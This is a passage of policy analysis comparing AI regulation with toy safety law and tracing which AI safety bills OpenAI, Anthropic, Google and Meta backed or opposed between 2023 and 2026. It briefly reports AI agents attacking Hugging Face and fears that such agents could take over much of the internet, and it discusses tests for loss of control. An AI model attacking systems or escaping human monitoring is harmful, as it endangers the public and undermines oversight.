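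The firewalled laboratory is probably the closest parallel. Frontier developers run many of their own safety tests, and the CPSC's conditions would suit them: confidential reporting to the regulator, immediate notice of any attempt to change a result, and regular re-examination by an outside accreditor. But anyone can buy a toy and measure the lead in it, so a dishonest laboratory always risks exposure. Accreditors can also check toy laboratories against published test methods and a numerical limit for lead. AI has no equally settled test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and outsiders may have no access to models that developers use only internally. In-house testing therefore needs more outside checking for AI than for toys. Mattel's late reports suggest that rules should also set a deadline for developers to report what they find.

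Exemptions for small companies transfer less easily to AI. A toy maker that sells fewer than 7,500 units can endanger only the children who come into contact with those toys, so Congress could offer relief at little risk. A small AI developer can release a model that millions of people copy, or have its model stolen, and an attack using that model could harm people who were never its customers. It would be safer to base exemptions on a model's capabilities than on its developer's sales.

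National borders protect people less from unsafe AI than from unsafe toys. Northup says that some foreign toy makers stopped selling in the United States because of the law's costs. Their exit kept any unsafe toys they made out of American shops, but an AI developer that leaves a country to avoid its safety rules can still cause a catastrophe there. Penalties based on worldwide revenue may extend a law's reach. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share, and they suspect that the GDPR's fines on global revenue were the reason. The fines in the EU's AI Act also depend on worldwide revenue, but a developer with no European business has little to fear from them.

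Regulators can also correct a mistake about toys more easily than one about AI models. Mattel could ask parents to return 2 million toys, but a developer can't recall a model once other people hold copies of it. This makes testing before release more valuable for AI than for toys.

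## Which AI rules the large developers have backed and opposed, 2023 to 2026

Large AI developers have asked for binding safety rules since 2023 but have also opposed many of the bills that would have created them. Their letters, testimony and political spending are a better guide to which rules they want than their general statements.

### Licences in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits, and said the rules should not slow down smaller companies or open-source projects. Microsoft proposed licences for advanced models and the data centres that train them the same year, according to a comparison of five companies' policy documents (Pielemeier,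 Kakkar and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*). In July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, as cars and aircraft do (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*).

A licensing rule would have applied to OpenAI first, because its GPT-4 was then the most capable model on sale. But it would also have protected OpenAI from followers, who would have had to wait for approval while OpenAI went on selling. Microsoft rents out data centres, so licensing them would have made it harder for new cloud companies to enter its market. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If he had wanted licences mainly to keep rivals out, he would have had more reason to ask for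 them in 2025, when several rivals had caught up.

OpenAI had argued for lighter rules in Europe before Altman's testimony. In September 2022, it sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might use it in risky ways. Google and Microsoft also wanted the AI Act to place most duties on the companies that apply a model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, that arrangement can make the finished product less safe.

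Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European companies much smaller than OpenAI, also lobbied in late 2023 against binding duties on general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments took up their case. Every company in this episode was trying to avoid costs of its own, which explains the lobbying without any theory about raising rivals' costs.

### The split over California's SB 1047

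In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill to set binding rules for models that cost more than $100 million to train and for expensive modifications of them. In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate risks to national security. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. Meta objected that a developer who gives a model away would be liable for what other people did with it.

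This opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that large developers want safety rules as a barrier against small ones. But a profit-seeking company would oppose a rule that exempts its rivals. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, also opposed SB 1047, although the bill exempted nearly all the companies they fund. They feared it would lead Meta and others to stop publishing the models that startups build on.

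In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature made several changes, including dropping a new state agency and the state's power to sue a developer over poor precautions before they caused any harm. The legislature made many of the changes, which weakened the bill. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety plans similar to those the bill required.

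Elon Musk also supported the bill, even though his company xAI was building a data centre large enough to train models the bill would cover. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it did not cover cheaper models that might be just as dangerous.

### Laws that require what companies already do

The bills that followed required much less and met much less opposition from large developers. In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wanted a national standard that would make developers publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. He said that Anthropic already did this and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, but that a law was needed because companies might stop as their models became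 more powerful.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed California's SB 53 that September. Less than six months later, it withdrew its own pledge to pause, which gives the argument some support.

OpenAI preferred a single national standard. In March 2025, it asked the White House to protect companies that cooperated with federal testers from state AI laws. In August, it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had signed both, so the change would have saved it work. It would also have given OpenAI a small advantage over entrants that had signed neither, since they would have had to meet the state's separate requirements.

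Anthropic criticised New York's RAISE Act at first. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. His objection suggests that Anthropic was not trying to burden small rivals, though he may have chosen an argument that would appeal to legislators. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the weaker version that the governor signed in December. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the bills that Anthropic has backed.

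These laws may burden Anthropic even less than they appear to. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concludes that it will write one version for the law and another "for real" if necessary. A company that can be fined for breaking the legal version has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the other version.

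California has also considered two bills that would shape the market for AI audits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Large developers have good commercial reasons to support both bills. They already pay for outside reviews, and legal protection is worth most to companies with a lot to lose in court. Support for these bills is therefore weak evidence that a company is worried about the race.

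### Anthropic's proposals for a power to block models

Anthropic began asking for more than disclosure in June 2026. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than governments could respond. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

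According to The Decoder, the law that Anthropic proposed would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending condition would cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue, which are exempt from most duties under the state laws. Covering them is consistent with wanting safer AI or with wanting to raise rivals' costs. But the proposal also exempts small competitors that spend little, and a company trying to raise rivals' costs would oppose that exemption.

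David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, was among the critics of a draft bill by Anthropic in October. He objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, this costs about $14 million, which many startups can raise. A threshold based only on computing power would therefore reach many small companies, but the revenue and spending conditions in the June proposal would exempt them.

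Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Meanwhile, Amodei had turned from testing to speed. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

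1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that a more capable version of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second step needs governments' help because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass.

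### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles. The law would bind only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
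2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for biological risks, cyber risks, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. A developer could not use a much more capable model to build future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
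5. An agency could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

The fifth principle replaces September's idea of limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In the second part of its coverage of the essay, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, explains that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer rather than simply slowing companies down. Like the quality standard in Qi's model, a threshold lets a developer proceed once it has done the safety work. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no actual threshold values. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, which is stricter than the licences Altman requested in 2023 and later opposed.

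Anthropic already does some of what the first three principles would require. It has begun to assess the risks of internal training and works with embedded evaluators, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A law would therefore require less new work from Anthropic than from a rival starting from nothing. According to thezvi, all the major developers already test their models before release and use outside testers, so a testing rule would change little unless failing a test had serious consequences.

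The waiting period would affect Anthropic much more. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, and the law would require a wait four to six times as long. If a company finishes a more capable model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps its newest model out of capability research for 8 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait does so for about half of it. A company that finished one every two months would always be a model behind in its own research. The rule would therefore most affect companies that improve their models quickly and depend on them for research. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google might be affected as much, since it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

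Amodei also says a federal law should leave states free to set stricter safety rules in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should still be liable if it carelessly causes harm. A company hoping to prevent stricter regulation would want neither. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors changed it in November to allow stricter state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, still wants a single national standard. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue, but this relies on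 its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

The charge of self-interest fits another part of the essay better. According to InfoCom, Amodei asks Congress to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to stop users there from accessing data centres remotely. These measures would cost Anthropic almost nothing and would weaken its Chinese competitors. He argues that a longer American lead would let American companies be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is true if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would lose sales, has argued against such restrictions all year.

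Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the essay appeared, according to Parekh. Investors apparently did not expect it to hurt the company, perhaps because they thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but President Trump would still have to sign a bill, and he has warned that strict rules could slow the country down.

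### What OpenAI, Google and Meta want

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. Five days later, Sam Altman wrote that he would welcome a federal framework, according to ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026). He thought companies could start work on common standards without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be the main testing body, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that the company's proposal doesn't address whether the center should be able to stop a release. OpenAI also wants every state law to require a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, until a national standard replaces the state laws.

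In October, Altman told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still had fundamentally different views of regulation. He also said the world would have to accept some hacking, fraud and other misuse in return for the benefits of AI, but not catastrophic risks or a loss of control (interview summarised in 444, *„A világnak el kell fogadnia”, hogy az AI előnyei érdekében*, 2026).

Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

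OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company will publish its progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals could then see how fast it was progressing, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But companies can compare perplexity only if they all test on the same text, and perplexity would not capture gains from better tools or more time to work on a problem.

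OpenAI complains in the essay, as a racing company would, that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It also says that pausing its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". Yet its proposal includes no penalty for a rival that ignores the limits. Parekh notes that the proposal doesn't specify an enforcer, a waiting period or a role for government.

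Google prefers a new body funded by the industry and supervised by the government. A developer would certify its own model to this body before a major release, and established audit firms would check once a year whether it had followed its own process. A company that already has a safety framework would pass easily, whether that framework is weak or strong.

Meta opposes reviews before release and argues that a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead. It would instead give the government access to partly trained models and technical staff. This position is consistent with Meta expecting to lose from a rule that favours the leaders, but also with Meta wanting to keep racing until it has caught up.

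### Political spending

Both sides of the dispute have spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group set up in 2025, wants light national rules in place of state laws. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta began a separate $65 million campaign in state elections in early 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

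Most of the early money therefore came from people and companies that wanted fewer state rules, including the president of a leading developer. They evidently did not expect those rules to protect them. Public First Action's donors may have had mixed motives, but Anthropic was paying to elect people who might regulate it more strictly than it wanted.

### The charge of self-interest and the replies

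Many critics of Anthropic object to who would write AI safety rules, but they rarely object to every rule. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses and is much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, made its objection in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, says that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let incumbents write them and keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also argues that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

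Amodei's essay partly answers Le Pogam's second point by asking for a defined administrative process, so that officials can't block models arbitrarily or in secret. It answers the first by proposing to exempt smaller companies. That would help Argil, but not a rival that grows large enough to compete at the frontier. The rules would start to apply to such a rival just when it most needed to catch up.

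*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published by the conservative website Hot Air, makes a harsher accusation. It claims that the outside evaluators who would police the industry belong to the same movement as Anthropic and share funders and personal ties with it. If so, a legal duty to hire evaluators would give Anthropic's allies power over its competitors. These ties are a real conflict of interest, but they do not show that Anthropic controls the evaluators. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random, which would stop a developer from picking a friendly one. This would help less if only a few organisations were qualified and most had similar ties.

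Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. He objects that Amodei proposed slowing the race when Amodei's own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Amodei accepts the last point, writing in the November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up.

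Writers who favour free markets, such as those at the R Street Institute, worry more about the cost of regulation itself. In January 2025, shortly before he became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson warned that rushing to regulate AI could strangle it. He also said the commission should stop large technology companies from controlling the innovators that threaten them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

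Some critics found Amodei's proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. It also reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi asks why Amodei doesn't say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would help show whether he opposes any pause or only one that others don't join.

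### Applying the tests of motive

A company's support for a rule is most informative when the rule would cost it more than its rivals.

| Episode | Who was bound | Who was exempt | Did the supporter's own costs rise most? | Motive it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for licences, 2023 | Developers of the most capable models | Smaller companies and open-source projects | Perhaps at first, since OpenAI led | Either |
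| OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Mainly companies that apply models | Mostly the developers | No, it would have saved money | Avoiding its own costs |
| Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Nearly all startups | No, large rivals faced similar duties | Relief from the race, but weakly |
| Support for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Mostly large frontier developers | Most companies with revenue below $500 million | No, supporters already did much of it | Either |
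| Anthropic's proposed duty to admit embedded evaluators, 2026 | All frontier companies | Smaller companies | No, Anthropic had already volunteered | Either |
| Anthropic's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, 2026 | All frontier companies | Smaller companies and safety research | Possibly, since it relies heavily on its own models | Relief from the race |
| Anthropic's proposed limits on chips for China, 2026 | Chip sellers, and Chinese developers indirectly | American developers | No | Either, with a clear commercial gain |
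| OpenAI's proposed capability limits, 2026 | All frontier developers, without enforcement | Not specified | The leader would reach each limit first | Relief from the race, but weakly |

Anthropic's support for the 60-day waiting period is the best evidence that it wants relief from the race and not just an advantage over its competitors. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic adopted the wait before any law required it, or kept supporting the proposal once Congress seemed ready to pass it.

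Helping rivals with compliance costs would be a clearer test, but it has hardly come up because most of these proposals exempt small companies completely. Such help would matter to developers just large enough to be covered. Google's plan for an industry-funded body raises the issue, since a flat fee would burden the smallest paying developers most, while a fee proportional to revenue, which is in effect what the FDA charges cigarette makers, would give Google one of the largest shares.
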